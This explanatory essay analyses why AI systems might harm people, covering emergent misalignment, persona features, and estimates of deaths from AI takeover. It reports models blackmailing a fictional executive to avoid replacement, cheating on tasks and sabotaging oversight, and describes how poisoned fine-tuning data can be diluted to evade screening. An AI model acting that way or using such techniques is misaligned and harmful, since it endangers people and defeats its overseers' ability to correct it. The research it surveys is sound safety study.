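This makes sense if training leads the model to infer what sort of assistant it is, an idea called the persona selection model. In an invented example, a model starts out treating a malicious assistant as a thousand times less likely than a helpful one. It expects a malicious assistant to put flaws in 80% of its code and a helpful one to do so in 5%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than helpful by 16, so after three flawed answers malicious is about four times as likely as helpful. If the user asked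 for the flaws, both assistants would supply them, so the answers wouldn't change the odds. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) includes the persona selection model among its possible explanations for how traits survive attempts to filter them out.

A careless assistant would also write insecure code, so the example doesn't explain why models become malicious instead of careless. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) partly explains this. A model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow subject, but general misbehaviour fits the training data better and is less affected by small disturbances. Researchers get the narrow version when they add a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour.

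### The villain a model already knows

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for what had changed inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after harmful training and tested which of these affected behaviour. They call the feature that most strongly controlled misalignment a "toxic persona". Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in models that had become misaligned.

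Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers, which is close to reversing the sign of a reward for accuracy. It became broadly misaligned too, and in its written reasoning it sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona. A reward is just a number, so it can't teach a model in detail how a villain behaves, as thousands of example answers like those in the insecure code experiment might. Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on an idea of malice that the model already had.

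Later research supports this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of a model's internal activity before the model has had any harmful training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four openly available models and made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by turning up individual features. To look for the source, they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

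Adopting a villainous character may be only part of how harmful training makes a model malicious. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether such training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes preserving that ability during harmful training to see whether the assistant still becomes more villainous.

The percentages also don't measure hatred. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control people, but also if it only promotes something illegal or unethical. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Robbing a bank harms people as a means to money, and a model could recommend it without having any feelings about people. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with the same overall rate on the standard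 questions can differ in the kinds of misbehaviour they show. The rate of answers in which a model wants people to suffer, with nothing to gain from it, would be a more useful measure of hostility than the overall rate.

### Training data that looks harmless

Screening the training data for malice may not prevent all this. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned but would pass a screen like the company's own. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

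Screening can also fail because an example's effect depends on the other examples in the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show this first with a harmless trait in *Homeopathic Learning: Diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect*. They told a small model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, a copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time if the message mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

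Clarke and colleagues think the ordinary lists give the model a contrast. In the first set, Michael's name always appears with the task of writing lists, so the model can't tell whether German goes with the name or the task. Once it has seen lists with neither the name nor any trace of German, it can connect German with Michael.

They got a similar result with misalignment. The bad examples showed an assistant cheating on small tasks, under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that instruction, a model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, the rate didn't change, so a developer who tested the model only in normal use would have missed the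 problem.

### Stories about evil AI

If models learn about villains from human writing, they have presumably learned about villainous AIs too. In May 2026, Anthropic said that "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" helped explain why its Claude 4 models had blackmailed Kyle, the fictional executive who planned to wipe them (Ars Technica, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, 2026).

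The research behind this statement is *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues. They considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour in its safety training, it might have spread from training on other skills, or the safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations, but in the blackmail test the model was working on its own and could send emails. Its safety training didn't cover that situation, so it treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it predicted an AI in such a story would do.

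Two of their findings fit this account. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. And misbehaviour fell when the researchers trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well, even though the stories didn't target situations like those in the tests. Training on a large set of these stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

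Models also learned more from examples that included reasons than from examples of good behaviour alone. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on a set of temptation examples 28 times as large.

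In a related experiment, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values, so the documents a model is trained on first can evidently affect what it learns from later training.

This evidence makes it plausible that stories of evil AI contributed to the blackmail, but it doesn't prove it, because stories of good AI might reduce blackmail whatever caused it. A more direct test would be to train two models from scratch, one with stories of evil AI and one without, and compare them. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research that traces villainous features back to web documents. It adds that text laid out as instructions and responses, or phrased the way models write, seems important for turning those features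 into misbehaviour.

Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind found a different cause for blackmail in a version of Google's Gemini. It came largely from the teacher model, an AI whose answers Gemini had learned to imitate. Replacing the teacher's answers to a small set of prompts with another teacher's answers removed the blackmail, but dropping those prompts altogether did not. This explains well how blackmail passes from one model to the next, but not how the teacher learned it, which could still be from science fiction.

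Even if Anthropic is right, its finding is mostly about harm as a means. Kutasov and colleagues give an example in which the blackmailing model reasons that being wiped would end its ability to serve American interests, and that Kyle's affair offers the most effective way to prevent this.

### A goal or a role?

An actor can play a murderer without wanting anyone dead, and a language model that calls for humans to be enslaved may likewise be playing a villain. If the model has a final goal of harming people, w is negative in every setting, whereas if it is playing a role, w appears negative only while something in its training or instructions keeps it in that role. Three kinds of evidence would help distinguish these possibilities.

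**Persistence across contexts.** A goal should show up wherever the model has a chance to act on it. Emergent misalignment has so far been inconsistent, which makes it look more like a role that certain prompts bring out than a goal. Even GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave acceptable answers to most questions, and it misbehaved more when it had to format its answers as code. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment completely with 200 examples of good behaviour. However, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*, misalignment that such remedies suppress on the standard test can return under prompts that resemble the original harmful training.

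The helpful character may itself be a role that the model doesn't always identify with. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap.

But inconsistent behaviour is weak evidence that a model has no fixed goal if the model can tell when someone is testing it. A hostile AI that wanted to avoid retraining would behave well under observation and badly elsewhere, so it would look inconsistent too. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to check whether the bad behaviour varies with the style of the prompt or with the chance of getting caught.

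A model can say that AIs should rule the world without giving anything up, so what it would give up to hurt someone is better evidence of whether it wants people harmed. Suppose a model earns points for solving problems and can give up some of them to delete a stranger's files, which gains it nothing. If it will give up as many as three points whether it is writing code, chatting or playing a game, it has something like a stable dislike of people, and researchers can measure that dislike by the number of points. If it gives up nine points in a spy story and none anywhere else, it is probably playing a character.

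The ordinary models in Anthropic's experiment never blackmailed Kyle when they had nothing to gain. Testing a model trained on insecure code under the same condition would be informative.

An AI that wanted people enslaved would plan toward that goal and have good reason to keep it secret. It would choose the more damaging of two options, try again after a failure, and conceal what it was doing. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", which fits a model that makes unplanned villainous remarks better than one that is pursuing a goal.

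Some findings are less reassuring. Betley and colleagues' models were also more willing to deceive. Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* describes a stronger result, in which experimental models that learned to cheat on tasks from a company's real training became broadly misaligned and sometimes attempted sabotage. Sabotage can take planning, but a model that has learned to cheat clearly benefits from weaker oversight, so the planning may well be aimed at succeeding rather than at making anyone suffer.

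On present evidence, role-playing seems the better explanation for most of the malicious talk, and instrumental reasoning for most of the malicious action. Models that can act in the world still warrant concern under either explanation. A model that plays a villain for an hour could do irreversible damage in that time if it has access to the right equipment, even if it goes back to being helpful afterwards.

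A role could also become a goal. If a model kept earning rewards while playing a hostile role, training would strengthen the role and might extend it to more situations, until few cues could make the model drop it. Macé and colleagues fear a similar sequence for spite, in which loose early motives become fixed and the AI then has a reason to protect them. Two hundred good examples might no longer be enough to remove the hostility, since the model could learn to imitate them while keeping its goal.

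## What if the AI's goals are about people but distorted?

Suppose the AI beside the river puts a drug in the water that makes everyone who drinks it feel content. It does this because it values their contentment as an end, not because it fears a shutdown or needs to get rid of coolant. The drug produces more contentment than clean water and good schools would. People who no longer mind when their children fall ill are badly off, but the AI counts the town as a success.

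This AI isn't hostile, and it isn't indifferent either. It has distorted concern, a final goal that is about people but differs from what is good for them. The formula U = G + wH has no room for it, because H is human welfare. We can make room by writing

U = G + wĤ

where Ĥ is whatever the AI counts as people doing well, such as how many of them are content or how often they smile.

Suppose all 10,000 residents are currently discontented, and the AI must give up one power plant to make the drug. At w = 0.00001, a contented town is worth a tenth of a plant to the AI, so it leaves people alone. At w = 0.001, the town is worth ten plants, so the AI drugs everybody. In the earlier examples a larger w made people safer, but here the AI that cares more does the harm. It also gives up a plant to do so, which only a hostile AI would do under the old formula.

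### Getting exactly what we asked for

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a series of goals, each meant to fix the one before. An AI whose goal is to make us smile paralyses our faces into constant smiles. If the goal rules out interfering with facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the programmers ask for happiness instead, it puts electrodes in our pleasure centres. It could meet that goal even better by copying our minds onto computers, recording one minute of drugged ecstasy and playing it on repeat.

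These are all perverse instantiations, which achieve a goal in a way the programmers didn't intend. The AI may understand that nobody meant this. But its goal is to make us happy, not to do what we meant, so it cares about what we meant only when that is useful, for example when it needs to pretend to share our aims.

Wishes go wrong in fairy tales too, but a commenter on *Superintelligence 12* points out that the genies often trick people on purpose, to prove a point about rash wishes. Unlike those genies, the AI in Bostrom's examples is not hostile to the wisher.

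Distorted concern can look like kindness for a long time. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can only do this by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money, so Ĥ and H rise together. They diverge once the AI is clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain, and it may hide this plan until nobody can stop it.

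Nobody gives a language model its goals as a single sentence, so these examples don't carry over directly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of their supplement, that the problem remains because an AI can learn the words "love" and "kindness" without pursuing what we mean by them. As one example of unintended behaviour, they say that today's AIs seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. An AI that wants its users' approval might do this, but so might one that has merely learned to agree with people and has no goal about them. Approval is still a plausible candidate for Ĥ, since developers often train models on what human raters like.

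In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt mentions an extreme version in which an AI rewires everyone's brain to highly approve of it. He considers this unlikely but would count it as killing people, because it would change them into extremely different people without their informed consent.

### Pets and substitutes

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Robert Sparrow (2024) discusses this remark in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. An AI that wanted people to be safe might keep them well fed and locked in, as a careful owner keeps a cat indoors. Sparrow objects that even a kind owner's pets are still pets, and that humanity should not embrace this status.

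ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, in *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, use the pets scenario as their example of an existential catastrophe that involves neither extinction nor immense suffering. The pets might even do well on a measure of welfare that covered only health and pleasure. To call their captivity a harm, we have to count freedom as part of what is good for people, or hold that being at someone else's mercy is bad however kindly they behave.

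An AI might also decide that something else would serve its goal better than people. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* describes an AI that maximizes human pleasure by filling vats with trillions of human dopamine circuits and dosing them with chemicals. The idea of a crude substitute goes back at least to a debate between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard that began in 2006, recounted in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. Yudkowsky asked whether a neural network trained to recognise smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it would, an AI that used the network to measure its success could meet its goal by making such pictures, without any people.

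Efficiency gives the AI a reason to make the switch. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so 8 billion people use about 800 billion watts. If a circuit that uses a thousandth of a watt satisfies the AI's idea of a person, the same power would run 800 trillion of them. Yudkowsky and Soares make the general point in *Resources for Chapter 5* that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks an AI that takes over with some fragment of a human-related goal would probably simulate low-fidelity humans who constantly tell it that it is doing amazing work.

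### Ending humanity to end suffering

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that fully respects the values we gave it and knows more about ethics than we do. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, or at least that being born human is. The AI arrives at it in four steps:

1. It studies conscious creatures and finds that their lives contain much more suffering and frustration than they notice, and almost never break even.
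2. It finds that suffering has an urgency that joy lacks, and that people already believe helping someone in pain matters more than making a happy person happier. It concludes that minimizing suffering is a higher value of ours than maximizing happiness.
3. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing.
4. It explains our disagreement by "existence bias", an evolved craving to go on living that keeps us from seeing our own best interest.

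The AI concludes that it would be best for all future conscious beings on Earth never to exist, and it decides to act benevolently.

Metzinger isn't predicting this, and he says that the claim about how much creatures suffer may be false. Anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children and don't call for killing anyone. His AI might only present its findings gently, though he expects humanity to declare war on it anyway. He also describes an alternative in which the AI helps us change our brains to make our lives worth living. That resembles the rewiring case. Whether it would be a rescue or a catastrophe depends largely on whether people agreed to it.

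In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor objects that there is no uniquely correct way to teach an AI ethics, so its makers' choices would largely determine what it concludes. If the AI inferred our values from how we behave, it could never find that we are biased toward living. It might find this if it asked what wiser and better-informed versions of us would want, but there are many ways to construct those versions. Gloor also thinks an AI that counts only suffering and happiness overlooks people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning.

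The objection carries extra weight because Gloor is sympathetic to Metzinger's values. He sees many reasons to put reducing suffering ahead of creating happiness, and finds substantial merit in the idea of existence bias. His objection makes it hard to accept Metzinger's stipulation that the AI has no alignment problem. Somebody had to decide that the AI could overrule nearly everyone about whether their lives are worth living, and that decision may have distorted its concern for people.

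### Utilitarians with too much power

An AI that wanted happiness could also kill everyone. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith points out that utilitarianism would do so "at least in theory, and given enough power". Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so an all-powerful utilitarian could get more by turning them into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible.

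Replacing pleasure with a richer goal wouldn't help, since existing people are unlikely to be the best possible arrangement of atoms for that goal either. A rule against killing might not help if the AI could break it for a large enough benefit, because galaxies full of bliss could easily be large enough.

The word "distorted" fits the AI with the smile goal, which has plainly missed the point, but it fits a utilitarian AI less well. Philosophers have defended utilitarianism for centuries, and such an AI may be right about what makes a life go well, though it would add up the good in all the lives it could create and give no special protection to the people who already exist.

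Carlsmith thinks most of us have something utilitarianism lacks, which he calls niceness. A nice agent gives other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight, which is different from caring about their welfare. The drug in the river might raise the residents' welfare on some accounts, but they don't want it, and a nice AI would count that against the plan. Carlsmith doesn't want preferences to be the only thing that counts, partly because sadists have preferences too.

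Niceness would protect the town only if the AI also respected the wishes people have before it interferes with them. Once the residents have drunk the water, they may well approve of the drug, so an AI that counted their later preferences could create the approval it needed.

### Harmful, but not wanted as harm

In the satisfied-goals test, we suppose that the AI's other goals are met and ask whether it still wants the harm. With the drug, the answer depends on whether we count a contented town among those other goals. If we do, the residents are already content and the AI has no use for the drug, so the harm looks instrumental. If we don't, the AI has all the power plants it wants and still wants to drug the town, just as the hostile AI still wanted to poison it. The same ambiguity arises with smiles, safety, substitutes and the absence of suffering.

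The removal test, which takes away the harm and leaves the rest of the plan alone, also gives different answers for different descriptions of the harm:

| What the AI wants | One description of the harm | Another description |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | People smile even at funerals: looks terminal | They are miserable behind the smile: incidental |
| Contented people | It alters their brains: instrumental | They lose interest in what they used to love: incidental |
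| Safe people | It locks them in: instrumental | They long for their freedom: incidental |
| As many substitutes as possible | It uses people's bodies as material: instrumental | People starve when the substitutes take up the farmland: incidental |
| No suffering | Humanity dies out: instrumental | The last people grieve: incidental, and unwelcome to the AI |

The smile case is the hardest. The AI wants people to smile at funerals, and smiling at funerals is bad for them, but it doesn't follow that the AI wants something bad for them. Similarly, Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but didn't want to marry his mother, because he didn't know that Jocasta was his mother. The AI, unlike Oedipus, may know exactly how people feel about their frozen faces, but their feelings still aren't why it wants the smiles.

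### Repairing the split

The simplest fix is to add a fourth category for distorted concern, which would remind developers that an AI can be dangerous without being hostile or indifferent. But this category would sort AIs by what their goals are about, while the other three sort harms by how they relate to a goal. If an AI used someone's body as material to make substitutes for people, that harm would belong in two categories.

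Another option is to widen terminal harm to include any harm that follows from fulfilling a final goal. This would fit how the AI with the drug behaves, since it gives up a plant to get what it wants. But a universe made of paperclips has no room for people, so the paperclip maximizer would also count as causing terminal harm, and very little harm would remain incidental.

Limiting the wider category to goals about people would solve that problem, but the category would still include both an AI that drugs a town out of concern and one that poisons it out of hatred. If the town were already content for good reasons, the first AI would have no reason to drug it, while the second would have a new reason to attack.

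We could also classify harms by what the AI believes it is doing. Metzinger's AI would then be a benefactor that may have made a mistake, which suggests arguing with it. This classification works badly for the smile maximizer, which needn't believe that it is helping anyone. It would also favor AIs that deceive themselves. Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to think its victim wasn't real, and a more capable AI might be equally good at finding reasons to think its victims were better off.

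The best fix is probably to keep the three kinds of harm and treat distorted concern as a motive, alongside hostility and indifference. In the drug case, the motive is distorted concern, the interference with people's brains is a means, and the neglect of their children is a by-product. The smiles at funerals still don't fit, because they are part of the AI's goal rather than a means or a by-product, but the AI doesn't value them as harm. Cases like this need a small category of their own.

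### Is a near miss worse than indifference?

An indifferent AI that has no use for people has no reason to keep them alive or create more of them. An AI with distorted concern for people may have reason to do both, so it could cause suffering on a larger scale. Brian Tomasik discusses this danger on the website Reducing Suffering, where he calls an almost successful attempt at alignment a "near miss".

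His extreme case is an AI whose goals are reversed by a single wrong sign. In a milder one, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each mind would suffer much less than if the AI had aimed at suffering, because the suffering is a by-product, but there could be an astronomical number of minds.

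People sometimes make mistakes like this. Some Buddhists set captive animals free as an act of mercy, but their concern for animals can lead hunters to trap birds just so they can be released. Tomasik cites a report that organisations ordered birds in bulk for release while hunters waited to catch them again.

Improving alignment could therefore make things worse for a while. With no alignment research, Tomasik expects something like a paperclip maximizer and almost no risk of a near miss. Perfect research would also remove that risk, so the risk must peak somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether we have passed the peak.

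An invented example shows what the argument turns on. Suppose more research would change the odds as follows:

| Outcome | Without the research | With it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent AI kills everyone | 90% | 50% | −1 |
| Near miss | 5% | 20% | −X |
| Success | 5% | 30% | +1 |

The expected value is −0.85 − 0.05X without the research and −0.2 − 0.2X with it, so the research is worth doing if a near miss is less than about 4.3 times as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks astronomical suffering is a thousand times as bad as extinction would reach the opposite conclusion, unless the research could be targeted specifically at near misses. Tomasik recommends such targeted research over increasing or reducing alignment work in general.

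He also gives reasons to doubt that near misses are worse overall. An AI that has learned most of what we value might avoid causing the worst agonies, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate people in unbearable pain if the simulations were useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create far fewer beings that can feel anything. He says he doesn't know enough to hold a firm opinion.

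Most of the cases in this section don't involve much suffering, which gives further grounds for doubt. Pets may be comfortable, a one-minute loop of ecstasy is presumably pleasant, and a smiley face feels nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that caring about us in the right way is a narrow target, and that an AI that missed it might easily end up with substitutes too simple to suffer. Greenblatt allows that preferences about people left over from training could make the universe somewhat worse than an empty one, but probably much less bad than one an AI had optimized for suffering.

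Success might also involve suffering. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that an AI aligned with our present values could lock in their flaws. If those values allow a great deal of suffering, as our treatment of farm animals suggests, the +1 in the table is too high. A near miss that got the flawed parts wrong could then conceivably be better than success.

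## How much of the danger does each kind of harm account for?

Few people have tried to estimate how many deaths each kind of harm would cause. The most detailed attempt is Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research. He assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over and asks how many of the people now alive would die and why. He counts people whom the AIs remake without their consent as dead. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

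His estimates don't include the probability of a takeover. Christiano, for comparison, has put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, so he expects about half of takeovers to be that deadly.

### Greenblatt's three causes of death

Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion, which would kill everyone unless the AIs had a reason to spare people. He thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a small reason, either because they care slightly or because someone else would pay them. He first puts the chance that a small reason wouldn't be enough at 20%, then lowers this to 15% because some AIs might care a lot. The chance that people are spared is therefore

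0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

which leaves a 28% chance that expansion kills a large share of them. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, so he settles on about 25%, with a 15% chance of extinction.

Averaged over all possible outcomes, he expects expansion to kill about 30% of people, though a toll near 30% needn't be likely. About 15 of those 30 percentage points come from extinction, 7 from disasters that kill most people but not all, and 7 from smaller disasters.

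The AIs might also kill people to take over or stay in power. If expansion hasn't already caused extinction, Greenblatt expects the AIs to kill about 25% of people for this reason, with a 5% chance that they kill everyone.

Finally, the AIs might want to kill people or do something to them that amounts to killing them. He gives this an 8% chance of causing mass death and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

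| Cause | Chance of mass death | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion hasn't caused extinction | Not given | 5% | 25% |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 8% | 4% | About 7% |

Greenblatt doesn't give the 7% figure himself. It is based on the assumption that a mass death short of extinction kills about 70% of people, as his figures for expansion imply.

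If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to extinction is

1 − 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 0.22

which Greenblatt rounds up to 25%. He then estimates that about 35% of people die in the cases without extinction, so the expected share of people killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of humanity. He doesn't show how he got the 35%, but it fits his other numbers. Without extinction, they imply that expansion kills about 16% of people, the takeover 21% and active wishes 3%. Together these come to about 36%, after allowing for people whom more than one cause would have killed.

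### From causes to kinds of harm

Deaths from expansion are mostly incidental, and deaths from the takeover are mostly instrumental. The takeover's 25% applies only in the 85% of cases where expansion hasn't killed everyone, so it is 21% overall. On these figures, roughly half the danger is incidental harm, a little over a third is instrumental harm, and an eighth comes from AIs with active wishes about people.

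The match isn't exact, because Greenblatt's expansion deaths include people the AIs kill for being slightly in the way, which is instrumental harm, and a takeover could also kill bystanders whose deaths serve no purpose.

The last eighth is the most mixed. It includes AIs that hate people, AIs with distorted concern that rewire everyone's brain to approve of them, and AIs that hurt people to carry out a threat, where the harm is usually instrumental. Greenblatt doesn't divide the 8% among these, so hostility's share must be smaller than an eighth, but we can't tell from his figures how much smaller.

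Christiano ranks the causes differently in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks the least likely cause is an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills them incidentally while taking resources. He thinks people are more likely to die because powerful AIs are fighting each other, because a weak AI needs to kill to win, or because an AI has some other preference that conflicts with people's survival.

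Christiano doubts that complete indifference will be the usual motive. That is mostly compatible with the idea that half the danger is incidental, because incidental harm doesn't require complete indifference. An AI that cares a little about people might still wreck the climate because it would otherwise fall behind a rival, and the resulting deaths would be a by-product.

### What if people fight back?

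John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, doubts that many people would die as a by-product. For that to happen, he argues, an AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care about people just enough to do this without killing them, but too little to mind killing billions afterwards. He thinks it much more likely that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and would either beat the AI early or become a threat it had to remove.

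Suppose an AI with w = 0 is building power plants, and the waste heat will make the Earth too hot to live on in five years. At first the deaths would be incidental by the removal test, because the AI would lose nothing if everyone had a heatproof shelter.

Then people start bombing the plants. Killing people now helps the AI, and the shelters would hinder its plan because survivors could come out and bomb more plants. The AI is still indifferent to people, but the harm has become instrumental. Most people would die in the war before the heat could kill them.

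If this happened in every case that Greenblatt attributes to expansion, instrumental harm would account for almost nine-tenths of the danger and incidental harm for almost none. The total number of deaths might not change much.

Whether Levin is right depends on how much damage people could still do. Greenblatt's expansion happens after the AIs have gained effectively all power, when people may be unable to bomb a plant. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could keep the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI in that position could lock people out of its factories and leave them to die of the heat, or spare them if it cared slightly about them.

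Levin's argument is stronger if the industry gets dangerously large before the AI is secure, because people would then have a reason to fight and some means of doing so.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin expects a takeover to kill either a small share of people or almost all of them. Deaths can rise very suddenly once a pandemic overwhelms hospitals, or once an army protecting civilians from a genocidal enemy loses. He also points out that about half of fatal airliner crashes kill everybody on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50% of the people on board.

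His estimates, which include the possibility that no AI takes over, are:

- a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people
- an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%
- a 29% chance that it kills everyone, or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo

Levin says this comes to about 89% expected deaths if there is a takeover. The arithmetic works if every takeover belongs to the last two groups and the middle group loses half its people on average:

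(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

But this excludes takeovers in which almost everyone lives. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the expected share of people killed would fall to about 70%. Greenblatt allows for them, so the gap between 50% and 89% comes partly from counting different outcomes.

The comparison with airliners also seems weak. Nobody chooses how many people a crash kills, but an AI that kills for a purpose has a reason to stop when more killing wouldn't help. In the discussion under Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would make a takeover any more likely to succeed than killing 30%. He guesses that even a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

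He also found it moderately persuasive that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Several commenters reply that coup leaders, unlike AIs, need people to rule over. This is a fair objection because an AI would have one less reason for restraint, but it would still need some reason to kill.

### Erratic AIs

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its options as carefully as Greenblatt assumes in his calculations. He says that when today's models defy people, it is usually because they have lapsed into a "hallucinatory, psychotic, or self-consciously malicious persona". He imagines a powerful AI running a physics experiment whose results so upset its picture of the world that it sets out to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself.

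An AI like that would give up some of its other goals to hurt people, so w in the formula would be below zero, at least for a while. Such an AI might not spare people even if doing so took very few resources. If this were common, terminal harm would account for more of the danger than Greenblatt thinks. Levin expects it in a significant fraction of cases but doesn't give a number.

Levin's description fits the models that turned villainous after training on insecure code well, but it mostly doesn't fit the more serious misbehaviour. The models that blackmailed Kyle were trying to avoid replacement or protect a goal. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task, though its bad arguments that the maintainer wasn't real look somewhat delusional. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports recent cases of AI agents acting "autonomously and maliciously", but an agent can do something malicious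 without wanting anyone to suffer. Levin's "usually" therefore seems too strong.

### Near-certain extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly everyone who discusses survivors is too hopeful. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They add that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty, and compare it to seeing a friend lift a vial of poison and shouting that the friend will die.

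The reporter who profiled Yudkowsky in DT Next's *DoomsdAI* recalls him saying there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill the reporter. This figure isn't conditional on a takeover. But if AI could kill the reporter only by taking over, then his estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill the reporter must be at least as high.

Neither he nor Soares divides the deaths by cause, and on their view this would be hard. Soares thinks an indifferent AI would have several reasons to kill us, each sufficient on its own. Removing one would therefore save nobody, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the deaths it causes. Greenblatt's causes overlap much less, so it makes more sense for him to give each one a share.

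Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Greenblatt mainly about whether an AI that cared slightly about people would protect them. They distinguish between an AI that has all our values but gives them little weight and an AI that has only some of our values. The first might give people a small, pleasant corner of the universe. They expect something more like the second, which might edit people to suit its tastes, as we might edit mosquitoes that kill children. Or it might count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal.

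So where Greenblatt expects a little care to prevent deaths, they expect it at best to replace indifference with distorted concern.

### Which guesses matter most?

Greenblatt's result depends most on his estimate of an 85% chance that AIs would have some reason to spare people. One commenter on his notes puts this chance at no more than 10–15%. If it were 12% and his other estimates stayed the same, the chance that people are spared would fall from 72% to about 10%, and expansion would become by far the largest cause of death. Doubling his 8% estimate for active wishes would make much less difference.

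The 85% in turn depends heavily on trade. In a later comment, Greenblatt gives a 35% chance that AIs would care enough by themselves. He gives a 75% chance that trade with aliens, or acausal trade, would provide enough of an incentive, provided that the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody pays more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

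which is almost exactly his original figure. But he accepts that they are correlated, since a world in which kindness is rare would also have fewer kind traders. If we leave out trade altogether and keep the 35%, the chance that expansion kills a large share of people rises to about 70%. Much of the optimism in his estimate thus comes from the actions of beings nobody has ever observed.

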